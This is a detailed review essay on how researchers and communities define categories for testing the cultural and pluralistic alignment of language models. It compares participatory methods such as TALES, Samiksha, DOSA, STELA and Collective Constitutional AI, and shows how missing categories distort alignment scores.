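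Both of these gaps involve India, where students wrote in English and often gave short answers that the researchers struggled to interpret, so language may explain some of the difference. The 50-point threshold was also high for groups of about 35 people, and people within each country gave such varied examples that few gaps could reach it.

In a second study, Hanel and colleagues gave 138 examples to students in Brazil and the United Kingdom, who matched each one to a value. The two groups mostly agreed, even on examples that only one country's students had thought of. They differed sharply on five, including "Living your own life and not following the crowd", which 83% of British students matched to freedom and 84% of Brazilians to self-discipline. In Schwartz's theory, these two values belong to opposing types.

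More detail therefore doesn't always reveal cultural differences. People in Cardiff and João Pessoa may see most situations in much the same way and a few quite differently. A developer can't tell which situations differ without asking about many of them, and a list of 15 topics doesn't show where to look.

### Differences inside a culture

A national average can hide differences just as a broad topic can. Lee and colleagues, whose DOVE system builds its categories from local writing, criticise existing tests for overlooking differences within cultures. Re³Culture measures these differences by comparing the average Schwartz profiles of groups defined by age, gender, region or ethnicity. On the questionnaire's six-point scale, groups within a culture differed by 0.306 points per value on average, while whole cultures differed by 0.354.

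The researchers probably overstate their case when they conclude that differences between groups within a culture approach or exceed those between cultures, because small groups differ more by chance. Suppose people's scores for a value typically vary by 0.9 points around the average. Two random groups of 30 people from the same population would then differ by about 0.19 points, and two random groups of 200 by only 0.07. So chance probably accounts for more of the 0.306 difference between groups within a culture than of the 0.354 difference between cultures. But chance doesn't explain all of the within-culture difference, since the researchers also found that demographic groups differed more from the whole community than random samples of its members did.

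Language models reproduced little of this variety. The researchers had models, including GPT-5.6 and Kimi K2.6, answer as members of each community, in some cases with a participant's age, gender and other details in the prompt. The simulated answers varied less across demographic profiles than those of real groups did. They matched the answers of adults under 45 better than those of older adults, and in Singapore they matched the Chinese, Malay and Indian communities better than smaller ones such as Eurasians.

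In nearly every culture, the simulated members also resembled what participants thought their community expected more than what participants personally valued. One prompt asked for values "widely shared" in the culture, which alone could produce this result. But other prompts asked for one respondent's personal view, and even with demographic details added, the models still matched some groups better than others. On the question about the spotlight, such a model would tend to recommend modesty to a Singaporean who personally prefers that achievement be rewarded.

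Giving the community's view may sometimes be right, for example when advising a foreigner who wants to avoid offending their hosts. But the researchers note that people's beliefs about what their community expects may repeat stereotypes or lag behind changes in what its members want. Developers who use simulated insiders to write a list of concerns could therefore end up listing what people assume others in their community care about.

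The study's quality checks may exaggerate the gap between personal and community views in the written answers. Reviewers sent work back if more than 80% of a participant's personal answers closely resembled their community answers. This rule, which didn't apply to the questionnaires, probably caught people who were copying and pasting, but it would also catch someone who really agreed with their community about nearly everything.

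Huang and colleagues found an even sharper contrast between models and people. Ten American and Chinese models, all since superseded, made almost identical choices across the dilemmas, with correlations of at least 0.99 between their value profiles. Correlations between pairs of people ranged from −0.79 to 0.98. Some of the variation between people was noise, since each person answered only about a hundred questions and gave the same answer to a repeated question just 69% of the time. But noise alone is unlikely to make two people's profiles nearly opposite. The models' choices also correlated 0.99 with the average of the human choices, so a developer who checked only the average would conclude that the models matched people almost perfectly.

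### The same answer for different reasons

A concrete situation can still be too broad a category if the dataset records only what people decided. In one Re³Culture question, neighbours are pressing residents to set their air conditioning to 25°C during a heatwave. Two participants in Singapore gave nearly the same answer, that neighbours should leave it to each person, but one ranked educating people with facts first and using resources wisely second, while the other ranked people's freedom to choose first. They would probably disagree about whether the government should run a campaign to persuade people, and a model that had learned only their shared answer could not predict what either would say about it.

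The researchers describe several such cases but don't say how common they are. They also looked at PRISM, an earlier dataset in which people talked with AI models and rated the responses. Developers often treat ratings like these as evidence of people's values. But in 775 conversations about values or controversial subjects, only 11.4% of people's comments cited agreement with their values as a reason for preferring a response, while 55.7% mentioned helpfulness. People may not state all their reasons, and a response that fits someone's values may strike them as helpful. Even so, inferring a culture's values from which responses its members liked would be risky.

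### How much freedom the participants had

The researchers say their situations reflect community members' judgements and not only models' predictions or theories. This is a clear improvement on CultureSPA, where nobody from the countries concerned checked the questions. But the participants could only choose from the situations that the researchers and their models had left in the pool.

The initial pool combined hundreds of thousands of real chatbot conversations, questions from earlier datasets, including AdAEM's, and new questions written with CAReDiO's method. GPT-5.2 did the first two of four screening steps, and language models also judged the other two.

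| Step | Questions that stayed in | Concerns it could remove |
|---|---|---|
| Values | Those where values decide the answer, not facts or explicit rules | Customs with a known rule, such as how much condolence money to give |
| Plausibility | Those scoring at least 3 out of 5 after a web search for real cases | Matters that people rarely discuss online |
| Disagreement | Those where models playing different cultures gave clearly different values and answers | Concerns that many cultures share, or that the models misunderstand |
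| Theory | Those central to an established theory of values | Anything that the theories have no place for |

The values step did not always apply its own standard correctly. In a test on 100 questions that people had already sorted, GPT-5.2 dropped 12 of the 55 it should have kept. Like CultureSPA's filter, the disagreement step can drop the very questions that the models get wrong.

The theory step limits the study most directly. It used Schwartz's values, Hofstede's dimensions and two similar frameworks, and a question passed only if giving their values different priorities could change the decision. The algorithm in the appendix also requires the question to be relevant to all four. These frameworks are very broad, so the step may not have removed many questions. But participants couldn't have chosen a concern that none of the frameworks covered, so we can't learn from the study whether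 insiders have such concerns.

The topics also came from researchers, who started with social theory and established surveys, then revised the list to fit clusters of questions in the pool. No subtopic mentions graves or ancestors. If the woman in Osaka had taken part, she would have had to choose among "religious practices and rituals", "following of traditions", "festivals and rituals" and "obligations and responsibilities of family members", which belong to three different topics. People in Japan could often choose a subtopic with ancestors in mind, and the results would still show only a little interest in each of religion, tradition and family.

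Participants could reject any question that they rated below 4, but the paper doesn't report how many they rejected. Giving a 4 was also the quickest way to continue the task. The distinctiveness rating required people to judge how other cultures would answer, which someone who has always lived in Osaka may not know. It also removed concerns that participants believed other cultures shared, however important those were at home. Reviewers could also overrule a participant by sending back a question that they thought clearly failed the same three tests.

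The list of values was even further from the participants' own words. To build it, the researchers collected 544,447 statements of value from seven models, which wrote most of them while playing people from 22 cultures. The researchers grouped these into 396 values using a version of DOVE's method. The most common was "maintaining social harmony and stability". The instructions for naming a group required general wording that would apply beyond the particular situation. This makes the names easy to understand, but it would turn a local idea such as *ren qing* into something like "returning favours". All but eight of the values came up for at least two of the 22 cultures.

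For each question, participants saw up to 12 of these values. When there were more than 12 candidates, the researchers reserved up to three places for values that a model had chosen while role-playing someone from the participant's culture. People in Japan and South Korea could therefore see different lists for the same question, and some of the difference in the values they chose may reflect how the models portrayed the two countries. Shorter lists included two unrelated values to test attention. Anyone who chose one had to recheck their work, even if they had a good reason to think it mattered.

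Participants could add a value if the list lacked one they needed. These additions would be the most direct evidence of what the models had missed, but neither the paper nor its appendices report how many values participants added or give any examples.

The analysis then hides any additions people made. Before comparing communities, the researchers matched each added value to the most similar one on the list. If someone in Osaka added "not letting the dead be lonely", it might become "honoring and preserving traditions". Schwartz's maps had a similar problem with single new values. The researchers could count the additions quite easily, since the records contain each participant's chosen values. If people rarely added anything, that would be some evidence that the models' list was good enough, although people in a hurry will usually just choose from the values they are shown.

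The dataset also contains 21,631 principles that participants wrote in their own words in each round, before seeing that round's question or list of values. None of the paper's main findings use them. The principles from each person's first round should show the least influence from the models' lists. A second group of insiders could check how many of these first-round principles have no good match among the 396 values.

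## Ways of involving communities, compared

Participants in Re³Culture could pick questions and rank values, but researchers and models had already filled the pool they picked from. *CALMA* (2025), which proposes a way to find out what particular groups want from a model, distinguishes deciding which axes to align a model along from deciding where on an existing axis it should sit. The woman in Osaka decides a position when she rates how much offerings to the dead matter, but to decide an axis she must be able to add offerings to a list that lacks them.

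Projects that involve communities often give people more say over positions than over axes. They differ mainly in what they ask people to do, which may be to criticise a model's writing, write questions, name important objects or propose rules.

### Marking what a model gets wrong

Insiders who can't state a rule can usually tell when someone has broken it. Bhagat, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *TALES*, used this ability to study how language models portray India in fiction. They had GPT-4 write stories in English about festivals, weddings, childhood and daily life, each about someone from a particular place. Nine people discussed the stories in focus groups of three, and another 15 read them individually. Everyone highlighted passages that seemed wrong and explained why. Two of the researchers and an outside colleague coded the comments, and the team grouped the 18 codes into seven kinds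 of misrepresentation:

| Category | In the story | The problem |
|---|---|---|
| Cultural inaccuracy | A wedding guest wears a *mundavalya*, a piece of jewellery | Only the bride and groom wear one |
| Unlikely scenario | The streets of Pune are decorated for one wedding | Hardly anyone could afford it |
| Cliché | Every South Indian household drinks filter coffee | Many people prefer tea |
| Oversimplification | Decorative art at a Kolkata wedding is *rangoli* | The local name is *alpana* |
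| Factual error | A boy rides from the edge of Jodhpur into the desert | There is no desert there |
| Linguistic inaccuracy | A *phuphaji* is an aunt | The word means a father's sister's husband |
| Logical error | The priest at a temple is Father Thomas | A priest with that name would serve a church |

Clichés are often accurate; people in South India do drink filter coffee, for example. The stories bothered readers because they relied on details that outsiders would recognise, and one reader concluded that "the writer is not from India". Wan and colleagues found a similar outsider's perspective in interview scripts, but they used another model to detect it.

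To find out how common these problems were, Bhagat and colleagues hired 108 native speakers from 71 cities, towns and villages as annotators. Six models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, wrote 540 stories in English and 13 Indian languages, five for each annotator. The annotators marked 2,925 misrepresentations, or 5.4 per story, and found at least one in 88% of the stories. Stories set in places with fewer than 100,000 people had about one more misrepresentation on average than stories set in cities of over a million.

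The 88% figure is easy to misread because it counts spelling mistakes as misrepresentations, and linguistic errors were the largest category in the Indian languages. The annotators had also just had an hour's training in finding faults. Only one person read each story, so we don't know how often a second reader from the same town would have agreed. Even so, five faults in about a thousand words is a lot, and in English the most common kind was cultural inaccuracy, at 0.8 per story.

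The annotators' comments also helped explain why the models went wrong. In one story, the food at a wedding in Odisha included *pakhala*, a dish of fermented rice, and an annotator objected that people don't typically serve it at weddings. GPT-4.1 turned the comment into a question about which of three local dishes is typically not served at weddings. Bhagat and colleagues produced 1,683 questions in this way, and 61 people checked and corrected them.

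On average, the models answered 76.9% of the questions correctly in English and 59.8% in the Indian languages. They did about as well on questions about mistakes in their own stories, averaging roughly 76% and 60%. Many of these mistakes were therefore about things the models could answer correctly when asked directly, so much of the failure lies in not using that knowledge when writing.

The gap between the languages is less certain, because the English and Indian-language questions came from different stories. Guessing probably also helped more in English, where 43% of the questions were multiple-choice or true-or-false, compared with 28% of the Indian-language ones. Because of guessing, both scores somewhat overstate what the models knew.

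The result implies that good scores on other people's questions don't show that a model has enough cultural knowledge to write the questions itself. A question about wedding dishes supplies the topic, but a model writing a story or a list of cultural questions has to bring up wedding dishes unprompted.

### What readers can't mark

Readers can react only to what a model has written. Bhagat and colleagues, not the participants, chose the four story topics, so a participant whose relatives had quarrelled over an inheritance had no story about inheritance to correct. The researchers were not outsiders, since they all live in India or have lived there for long periods. For the larger study, they wrote 12 new prompts based on Hofstede's model of culture as layers of symbols, heroes, rituals and values.

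The seven categories came from the comments of 24 people at one academic institution. Their average age was about 24, and 17 of them were men. They were well placed to notice an odd school routine, but probably less so to notice what a wedding story leaves out about the work of the bride's mother. When the researchers applied the categories to all the comments again, every comment fit, but older or less educated readers might have had different complaints.

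The categories also classify mistakes rather than community concerns, so they can help a developer see how a story about a funeral might go wrong, but not decide whether to ask about funerals at all.

Counting mistakes can favor models that leave culture out. Llama 3.3 made the fewest mistakes per story (3.5, compared with 3.9 for Gemini 2.5 Pro). But Gemini's stories mentioned an average of 87 culturally specific items, such as foods and rituals, and Llama's only 46. Annotators rated Gemini's stories 4.1 out of 5 for relatability, and Llama's 3.3. Across all the stories, the number of mistakes correlated only weakly with this rating (−0.27), so readers seem to have wanted more from a story than an absence of mistakes. Some people also rate everything generously, which would weaken the correlation.

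People do sometimes notice what is missing. In *Toward Cultural Alignment*, Ochieng, Ali and colleagues (2026) had 19 people from five African communities assess 199 illustrated stories about living with diabetes, then held 15 focus groups. The readers found many mistakes, such as a model describing *umxhentso*, a Xhosa dance, as a food. But they also criticised stories with no obvious mistakes, and a Xhosa reader called one "a story anybody from any culture could narrate". The researchers therefore included omission among their eight kinds of misalignment.

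Readers can thus tell that a story about diabetes lacks local detail. But showing them more diabetes stories would not reveal what they want a model to know about land disputes or burials.

One approach that takes little extra work is to let participants suggest the next round of material. In *AI's Regimes of Representation* (2023), a study of AI-generated images of South Asia, researchers collected suggestions during and after a first focus group and used them to write the prompts for the images that the second group discussed three weeks later.

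### Asking people to write the questions

Insiders can also write the test questions themselves. *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (Hamna, Bhat and colleagues, 2025) describes one such test, CulturalBench, which has human-written questions covering 45 regions. Even GPT-4o scored badly on it, especially for underrepresented cultures. But a test that scores models by accuracy needs questions with right answers, so "What do guests bring to a funeral?" would suit it better than "What do families argue about after a funeral?"

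*Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* uses a test built from indigenous Igbo sources in six domains and verified by native speakers. It argues that multiple-choice questions let pattern-matching pass for understanding. Most models lacked much of the cultural knowledge even in English and did not do significantly worse on it in Igbo, so the problem was not just translation.

Samiksha is probably the most thorough recent attempt at a community-led evaluation. Hamna and colleagues ran it in India in 2025 to test chatbots on health. Staff from five civil-society organisations told the researchers what people ask about health and what makes an answer good or bad. The researchers used these interviews to draw up eight themes, such as maternal health and senior care, plus a category for everything else. Fifteen native speakers of Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam then wrote 810 questions.

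Few of these questions resemble those in a textbook. One person asked whether it was true, as a friend had said, that women who wear jeans at night are less likely to have children. Another asked what to do when older women in the family say to breastfeed a baby immediately after birth but hospital doctors prevent it. That question would fall under infant feeding in a list of medical topics, but the writer must also decide whether to obey the family or the doctors.

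The project also showed how easily examples influence people. After the researchers gave an example about snakebite, several people wrote about rat bites. Because each theme got the same number of questions, the totals can't show which themes matter most. Repetition within a theme is more informative. Several questions were about loneliness in old age, and Hamna and colleagues sensibly suggest keeping such near-duplicates because they may reflect a shared concern.

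### Asking people what is important

*DOSA* (Seth, Ahuja and colleagues, 2024) asked people from 18 Indian states to name five "social artefacts" that were important to their cultural identity and that others from their state would know. It set no topics in advance. The answers came to 267 items, including foods, landmarks, rituals, textiles, dances and political figures.

New participants from each state then played a version of the word game Taboo in pairs. One player described an item in up to five clues, without using synonyms for it, and the other had two guesses. The clues showed how insiders talk about the items. For example, a player might describe the city of Benaras with a clue about a well-known film instead of its most famous temple.

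Afterwards, the researchers asked the players what else belonged on the list. The players added 348 items, more than the survey had produced, bringing the total to 615 from 260 participants. Players said that many of the survey's items were already popular across India, and one said the game had reminded them of things "that are very implicit to us". Models had much more trouble identifying the added items from their clues than the survey's items.

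Researchers who rely on free listing alone may overestimate how well models know a culture, as Seth and colleagues would have if they had stopped after the survey. The game may not account for all the extra items, because its players were not the people who took the survey, and they answered in pairs. Players from Assam added 56 items to the survey's 11, while players from Delhi added none, which suggests that the result depends heavily on who takes part. The researchers also raise the question of "whom to consult".

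The project left the categories open but still restricted what people could say. It ran in English, and the survey required respondents to have at least 12 years of schooling. It also asked for named, widely recognised things, so someone whose main concern was a family's duty to a widowed aunt would have struggled to present that duty as an artefact.

### Asking people for rules

Other researchers have asked communities how a chatbot should behave. In *STELA*, Bergman, Marchal and colleagues (2024) held eight focus groups with 44 people in the United States, with separate sessions for women and for Latino, African American and Southeast Asian participants. Each group read short chatbot conversations and discussed whether the replies were appropriate. The researchers turned the participants' comments into 38 rules, including one against assuming anything about a user's identity, preferences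 or intentions.

They then compared these rules with those developers had written for three models. Impartiality accounted for 21% of the themes in the community rules, 4% in the rules for DeepMind's Sparrow, and 0% in the rules for Claude and Llama 2.

The rules for Claude and Llama 2 include human rights such as privacy, which never came up in the focus groups. The participants may have cared about privacy but had little reason to bring it up, because specialists in online abuse had chosen the themes and the researchers had picked conversations in which the chatbot might be offensive or biased. The choice of conversations may also explain the emphasis on impartiality.

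To guard against this, Bergman and colleagues asked each community in the first session what was missing from the themes, and added the answers to the material for the second session. Any project that shows people samples could do the same.

In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) gave people more freedom to raise subjects. They asked 1,002 American adults, selected to match the population in age, gender, income and region, to propose rules for an AI chatbot and vote on each other's proposals. Participants wrote 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. After the researchers removed duplicates and statements that were offensive, irrelevant or unintelligible, 275 remained.

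They chose among these by "group-aware consensus". A program sorted the voters into groups with similar voting patterns, and the score of a statement *s* was the product of its approval rates in each group *g*:

$$\text{GAC}(s) = \prod_{g \in G} P(\text{agree} \mid g, s)$$

The program found two groups. Suppose 95% of the larger group, with two thirds of the voters, agree with a statement, but only 40% of the smaller group do. About 77% of all voters agree, so the statement would easily win an ordinary vote. But its score is 0.95 × 0.40 = 0.38, far below the cut-off of 0.723, so the researchers would leave it out.

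They trained a model on the statements that passed. About half of the ideas overlapped with the "constitution", or written principles, that Anthropic used for Claude. The public's version put more emphasis on objectivity and accessibility for people with disabilities.

The researchers still set some limits. They removed "The AI should report illegal activity" because a model could not do so, and they chose a cut-off that left 95 ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's constitution. One-line statements also leave little room for explanation. Someone could propose that a chatbot should respect the dead, but voters would not learn what that person means by respect.

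### The methods side by side

| Project | Who set the subject | What people worked from | Who sorted the answers | People | What it would probably miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TALES, Bhagat and colleagues | Researchers | Models' stories | Researchers | 24, then 108 | Subjects that no story raised |
| Samiksha, Hamna and colleagues | Researchers chose health; organisations suggested themes | Themes and example questions | Researchers | 5 organisations, 26 workers | Which themes matter most |
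| DOSA, Seth and colleagues | Researchers asked for artefacts; participants chose which | An open question, then a game | Researchers | 260 | Duties, disputes and private matters |
| STELA, Bergman and colleagues | Specialists, with additions from participants | Chatbot conversations | Researchers, with expert review | 44 | Concerns unrelated to the samples |
| Collective Constitutional AI, Huang and colleagues | Researchers asked for rules; participants chose which | Example rules and each other's proposals | Researchers and a voting formula | 1,002 | Concerns of small groups, or ones that need explaining |

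In every project, the researchers sorted the answers, and participants had no chance to approve or reject the finished product. In Collective Constitutional AI, votes decided which statements were kept, but nobody voted on the list after the researchers had merged and reworded the statements. STELA's researchers had outside experts check the rules against what participants had said. Asking a few of the participants to check the rules would have been a more direct test.

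Communities can also lose influence when a model does the scoring, which limits the value of good questions from insiders. Samiksha's human judges preferred the answers of Qwen3, a Chinese model, but GPT-4o, as judge, preferred those of the Indian model Sarvam-M. In the African study, Xichangana readers from Mozambique gave their stories an average of 24.5 out of 100, while the AI judges scored the same stories 35 to 45 points higher.

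The number of people a project needs depends on its purpose. Two dozen readers were enough to identify seven kinds of mistake, but finding out how common each kind is in a given place would take many more. TALES covered 71 places with 108 annotators, or one or two people per place. Even a thousand voters can be too few. Huang and colleagues' 38,252 votes average at most 139 for each of the 275 statements, with about 49 of those from the smaller opinion group. If 85% of those 49 agree, the margin of error is about ten percentage points, so chance could easily have determined which side of the cut-off the closest statements fell on.

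### Gatekeepers

Whoever recruits the participants can influence the result. Samiksha's researchers chose the five organisations, and each organisation chose its own representative. An organisation that works on tuberculosis will tend to hear about tuberculosis. The organisations also gave conflicting advice. One wanted chatbots to be reassuring, even slightly optimistic, while another wanted them to give complete facts with references.

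Familiarity with AI and age are less obvious filters. All of Samiksha's question writers used chatbots regularly, and Huang and colleagues screened out anyone who had not heard of generative AI, because their pilot produced poor data without this filter. Both choices are reasonable, but they exclude people who may have very different concerns. The oldest of Samiksha's 15 writers was 36, so the questions about caring for elderly parents came from the children's generation.

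Gatekeepers can also bring up subjects that individuals might avoid. The organisations told Hamna and colleagues that users, particularly women, may find it easier to raise sensitive matters with a chatbot than with their families. The researchers therefore kept reproductive health as a theme and let writers skip it. Strangers doing a paid task might never have mentioned it on their own.

The representatives stressed that their views could not replace those of users. A developer could follow that advice by recruiting some people through organisations and others independently, then comparing the concerns each group raises. If only the organisations mention a subject, they may be promoting their own work, or they may know about something that people keep quiet. A few private interviews could help the developer find out which.

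### Pay and power

Critics also worry that developers use participation to get cheap labour and a claim to legitimacy. The five organisations in Samiksha received no payment, although the researchers plan to introduce payment as the project grows. The writers earned 10 rupees (about 12 US cents) per question, or roughly 500 rupees each for about 50 questions.

For *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics*, Johnson, Sudharsan and colleagues (2026) held hour-long workshops and paid participants £75 in Britain and 500 rupees (less than £5) in India. Lower living costs in India explain some of the difference, but probably not all of it.

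The same study gives a good reason to involve people anyway. Its 27 participants were blind and partially sighted people in Britain and people from the Indian states of Kerala and Tamil Nadu. They discussed what makes an image of a culturally important object acceptable, and the researchers turned their views into criteria for six objects. GPT-4o also wrote criteria for each object. Its list for the *kasavu* saree, a white and gold garment from Kerala, overlapped substantially with the participants' list. But GPT-4o's criteria for a braille notetaker required a visual display, which is no use to a blind person, and its criteria for the *mridangam*, a drum, omitted the black circle on the drumhead that is essential to the tone.

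A better model would probably make fewer mistakes like these, but even one that knew everything about notetakers could not decide for the blind participants how the devices should be shown. They wanted images of notetakers to have a braille keyboard, although real ones often have an ordinary keyboard. They felt that braille keyboards better represented their tactile culture and supported their campaign for public investment in accessible technology.

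Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that they consulted people without giving them power over the research, and that this can be exploitative if researchers misuse the results or pay too little. They also point out that short workshops demand less of people who may already be overburdened, so a longer process is not always fairer. Researchers could answer some of the criticism by paying participants decently and telling them honestly what will happen to the results. Developers could also let participants reject the final list, which would take little extra effort.

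None of these methods would be practical for thousands of communities. To save effort, Johnson and colleagues suggest first showing people a model's criteria and holding full workshops only where their views differ from the model's criteria. This seems sensible for judging a saree, where people know what to look for. It is riskier for listing concerns, because the model's list could anchor people's answers.

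### Disagreement within a community

A community's answer may also reflect only the majority's view. Johnson and colleagues' participants disagreed on 33% of the images, and the researchers left out any criterion that was highly contested. For example, blind participants disagreed about whether an image of a guide cane could show red reflective tape, so the criteria don't mention tape. The researchers admit that this approach risks repeating dominant views.

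*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) makes a similar objection to Collective Constitutional AI, describing it as a kind of majority rule. Group-aware consensus partly answers this objection, because a statement fails if either opinion group largely rejects it. But it protects only groups that the program detects. For example, the larger group might have 700 people, including 20 members of a small religious community. If all 20 reject a statement that everyone else accepts, more than 97% of the group still approves of it, and the statement passes.

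In STELA, by contrast, two researchers separately drew rules from the discussions, and the final set included any rule that either of them found. This makes a minority's concern more likely to be included, but the researchers also merged similar rules from different communities, which can hide differences between those communities.

Readers can have a low agreement score even when they share the same overall judgment. In the African study, agreement on the stories' scores ranged from 0.81 among Hausa readers to 0.33 among Xichangana readers, where 1 is perfect agreement. But the Xichangana readers gave nearly all their stories low marks, so they agreed that the stories were bad and differed only over how bad. Ochieng and colleagues also devoted one focus group session in each community to stories that readers had disagreed on. Participants explained their reasons and could then change their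 minds or keep their original view.

Disagreement is less of a problem for a list of questions than for a marking scheme. For example, blind people disagree about whether a cane with red tape is acceptable. Someone scoring images has to decide whether it is, but for someone writing questions, the disagreement is a good reason to ask about the tape.

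## What missing categories do to pluralistic alignment

If nobody writes the question about red tape, a model's score doesn't drop even if it would have answered that question wrong. A simple calculation shows how much this can distort an alignment score.

Suppose a model satisfies insiders 90% of the time on the concerns that a list covers, and insiders would give those concerns 80% of the total weight. On the concerns that the list leaves out, the model satisfies them only half the time. The developer reports 90%, but the true figure is

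$$0.80 \times 90\% + 0.20 \times 50\% = 82\%$$

In general, if coverage is *c*, the reported score is too high by (1 − *c*) times the difference between the model's scores on covered and missing concerns. Here that is 0.20 × 40, or eight points.

The developer can estimate *c* from insiders' free lists, but the true figure could still be anywhere from 72% to 92%, depending on how the model does on the missing concerns. For the five-item list of funeral concerns in Osaka, which covered 62% of insider salience, the range would be 56% to 94%.

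Missing concerns can also make the worse of two models look better. A second model that scored 88% on covered concerns and 70% on missing ones would have a true score of about 84%, but the developer would choose the first model because its reported score is 90%. Further training could raise that reported score to 95% while the first model's score on missing concerns fell from 50% to 25%, which would lower its true score to 81%.

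There is some evidence that results on covered concerns don't predict results on missing ones, which makes the gaps matter more. *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models on 15 questions about American political controversies and 45 on broader subjects from the PRISM dataset. OpenAI's o4-mini did best on the political questions but worst on the others when views were weighted by popularity. With so few political questions, chance may explain some of the reversal.

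In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) had five models answer Hofstede's survey as people from 65 countries, and grouped the countries by all six dimensions the survey now measures. Groupings based on only one or two dimensions matched the full grouping little better than chance, and the same was true of real people's answers. This suggests that a few values are a poor guide to the rest of a culture, but the evidence is indirect because it concerns which countries resemble each other, not how accurate the models were.

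### Showing the range of views

Poole-Dayan and colleagues measured Overton pluralism, which is how fully an answer shows the range of reasonable views. They had 1,208 Americans write their own views on three questions each, vote on other people's statements, and rate how well the models' answers represented them. A program then grouped people who voted alike. A model counted as covering a group's view if the group rated its answer at least 4 out of 5 on average. The models covered about 39% of views.

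These categories are fairly close to insiders' own, because they come from the participants' votes. But the questions came from existing datasets, and a model could not be penalized for omitting a view that nobody in the American sample held. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) reviewed 70 works and found only four that tested Overton pluralism against a clearly defined population. None of the four tested it separately by country or by group within a population, so they can't show whether a model's answer about funerals includes the views people hold in Japan.

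An answer's score also depends on how views are weighted. Poole-Dayan and colleagues found six views on gun control. An answer that reflected two of them, held by 61% and 5% of participants, would score 0.33 if all views counted equally and about 0.66 if they were weighted by popularity. Equal weighting fits the definition of Overton pluralism better, but it counts a very rare view as much as a common one.

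Redrawing the boundaries can change a score just as much. If the researchers had merged the four missing views into one, the same answer would have scored 0.67 with equal weights. *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives* (2026) found a similar effect in book reviews. Google's Gemini 2.5 covered 98% of the broad aspects that human reviewers discussed, but all the models covered considerably fewer of the finer perspectives. An answer could get full marks on a test that divided views on funerals into "religious" and "secular", even if the woman in Osaka would not recognise her own view in it.

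### Adopting a particular outlook

When a user asks a steerable model to answer as a Japanese person, gaps in its training list are hard to notice. If the list had nothing on ancestors, the model may give its default views about them while still speaking as a Japanese person. CultureSPA's filter makes this more likely because it drops the questions on which the model gives its default views.

A model that weights categories poorly might bring up politics where a Japanese person would talk about family. Badly drawn boundaries between categories can make a request ambiguous. Someone who asks for a Buddhist view may get doctrine when they wanted to know what families do, because the developer filed Buddhism under religion rather than culture. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) warn in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* that attributes defined too broadly can flatten or stereotype the people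 they describe.

Current tests suggest that steering is unreliable even on listed topics. Khan and colleagues asked five models to answer 180 opinion questions as people from 15 countries. With a version of anthropological prompting, the gap between the models' answers and a country's answers was on average 6.14 times the gap between two countries' answers. With prompts that a program had optimised on half the questions, the ratio was 1.94.

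The first ratio, 6.14, looks too high. The researchers put the spread between countries at 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1, so that ratio would mean the models were off by roughly 0.7 on a typical question. Both ratios may also be inflated because a model had to choose one of four options, while a national average can fall between them. Still, even a ratio well below 1.94 could mean a neighbouring country's survey was a better guide than the model.

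### Matching a population's answers

Distributional pluralism aims to match the share of people who give each answer. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) names OpinionsQA and GlobalOpinionsQA, both built from surveys, as widely used tests of it. A survey can leave out an answer as well as a topic. Earlier researchers forced OpenAI's GPT-4o to choose between saving lives in different countries, and reported that it valued Pakistani lives more than Chinese ones, and Chinese lives more than American ones. Khan and colleagues also found unequal preferences using a four-point scale, but when they added a neutral option, GPT-4o chose it every time.

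The neutral answer may only be a trained response, so the forced choices could still reflect a real tendency. But leaving out the neutral option made the model appear to have a firm ranking of nationalities, which did not show up when that option was available.

Misweighting topics affects a test's overall score. If a test has 80 questions on politics and 20 on family, a model that matches people 95% of the time on politics and 65% on family will score 89%. If insiders care equally about the two topics, the score should be 80%.

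Missing categories of people can also hide errors. Wu and Bodhwani give the example of two equally large groups, one in which 80% choose an answer and one in which 20% do. A model that reversed these figures would match the overall 50% exactly but be wrong by 60 percentage points about each group.

A model can also match people's answers to each question but miss how their concerns fit together. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (Libovický, 2026) compared four small models' answers with people's answers to 143 World Values Survey questions. Mistral's average answers were about as close to Americans' as those of some other Western countries. But its pattern of correlations between questions differed from the American pattern by 1.62, compared with at most 0.95 between any two countries. Libovický treated each conversation with the model as one respondent, which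 is debatable because runs of a model differ partly by chance. The method could still detect a model that gives typical answers about religion and family separately but misses how people connect them.

Distributional tests also can't show which topics a model would raise unprompted. In *Narrowing the Horizon*, Peter, Simperl and Devlin (2026) point out that researchers on pluralism usually study whose opinions a model reflects, not the range of topics it mentions. They collected 92,800 short answers about solutions to climate change from 29 models, grouped the keywords into 48 topics, and compared models before and after the later stages of training. A developer could ask about funerals and compare the answers in the same way to see whether training had made a model mention graves less often. The method would not reveal a topic that the model had never mentioned.

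### Four criticisms of current tests

In *Hire Your Anthropologist!*, AlKhamissi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) report reviewing 20 hand-picked tests of culture and bias, though their table has 21 rows. They distinguish tests that treat culture as knowledge, as preferences, as behaviour in a particular situation, or as a source of bias, and argue that most prominent tests rely on the first two. They also looked for six faults in the tests. Three of the four authors also worked on anthropological prompting.

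| Fault | Tests with it, out of 21 |
|---|---|
| Material comes from online platforms with mostly Western, urban users | 20 |
| A few annotators stand for a whole culture | 16 |
| Survey scales replace moral reasoning | 7 |
| Countries stand for cultures | 6 |
| The majority's answer counts as everyone's | 6 |
| Questions lack context | 4 |

These counts are rough. The review criticizes one test, LLM-GLOBE, in its text for relying too heavily on a few annotators, but does not mark that fault in its table. It also doesn't measure how much any fault changes a model's score. A test could avoid all six faults and still omit important topics, since incompleteness is not on the list.

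Cha and colleagues (2025) argue more broadly in *Culture is Everywhere* that most tests treat culture as trivia and overlook it in supposedly neutral tasks. For instance, Korean emails to a superior often open with a remark about the season, but a test of email writing based on English habits would not check for one. They cite an analysis finding that 28% of MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge, requires culturally sensitive knowledge. The paper is a position paper with no experiment of its own, but the examples show that even a complete list of "cultural" topics would miss some of what matters to insiders. For example, a Korean user was offended when ChatGPT switched to informal speech, even though the user was not asking it about culture.

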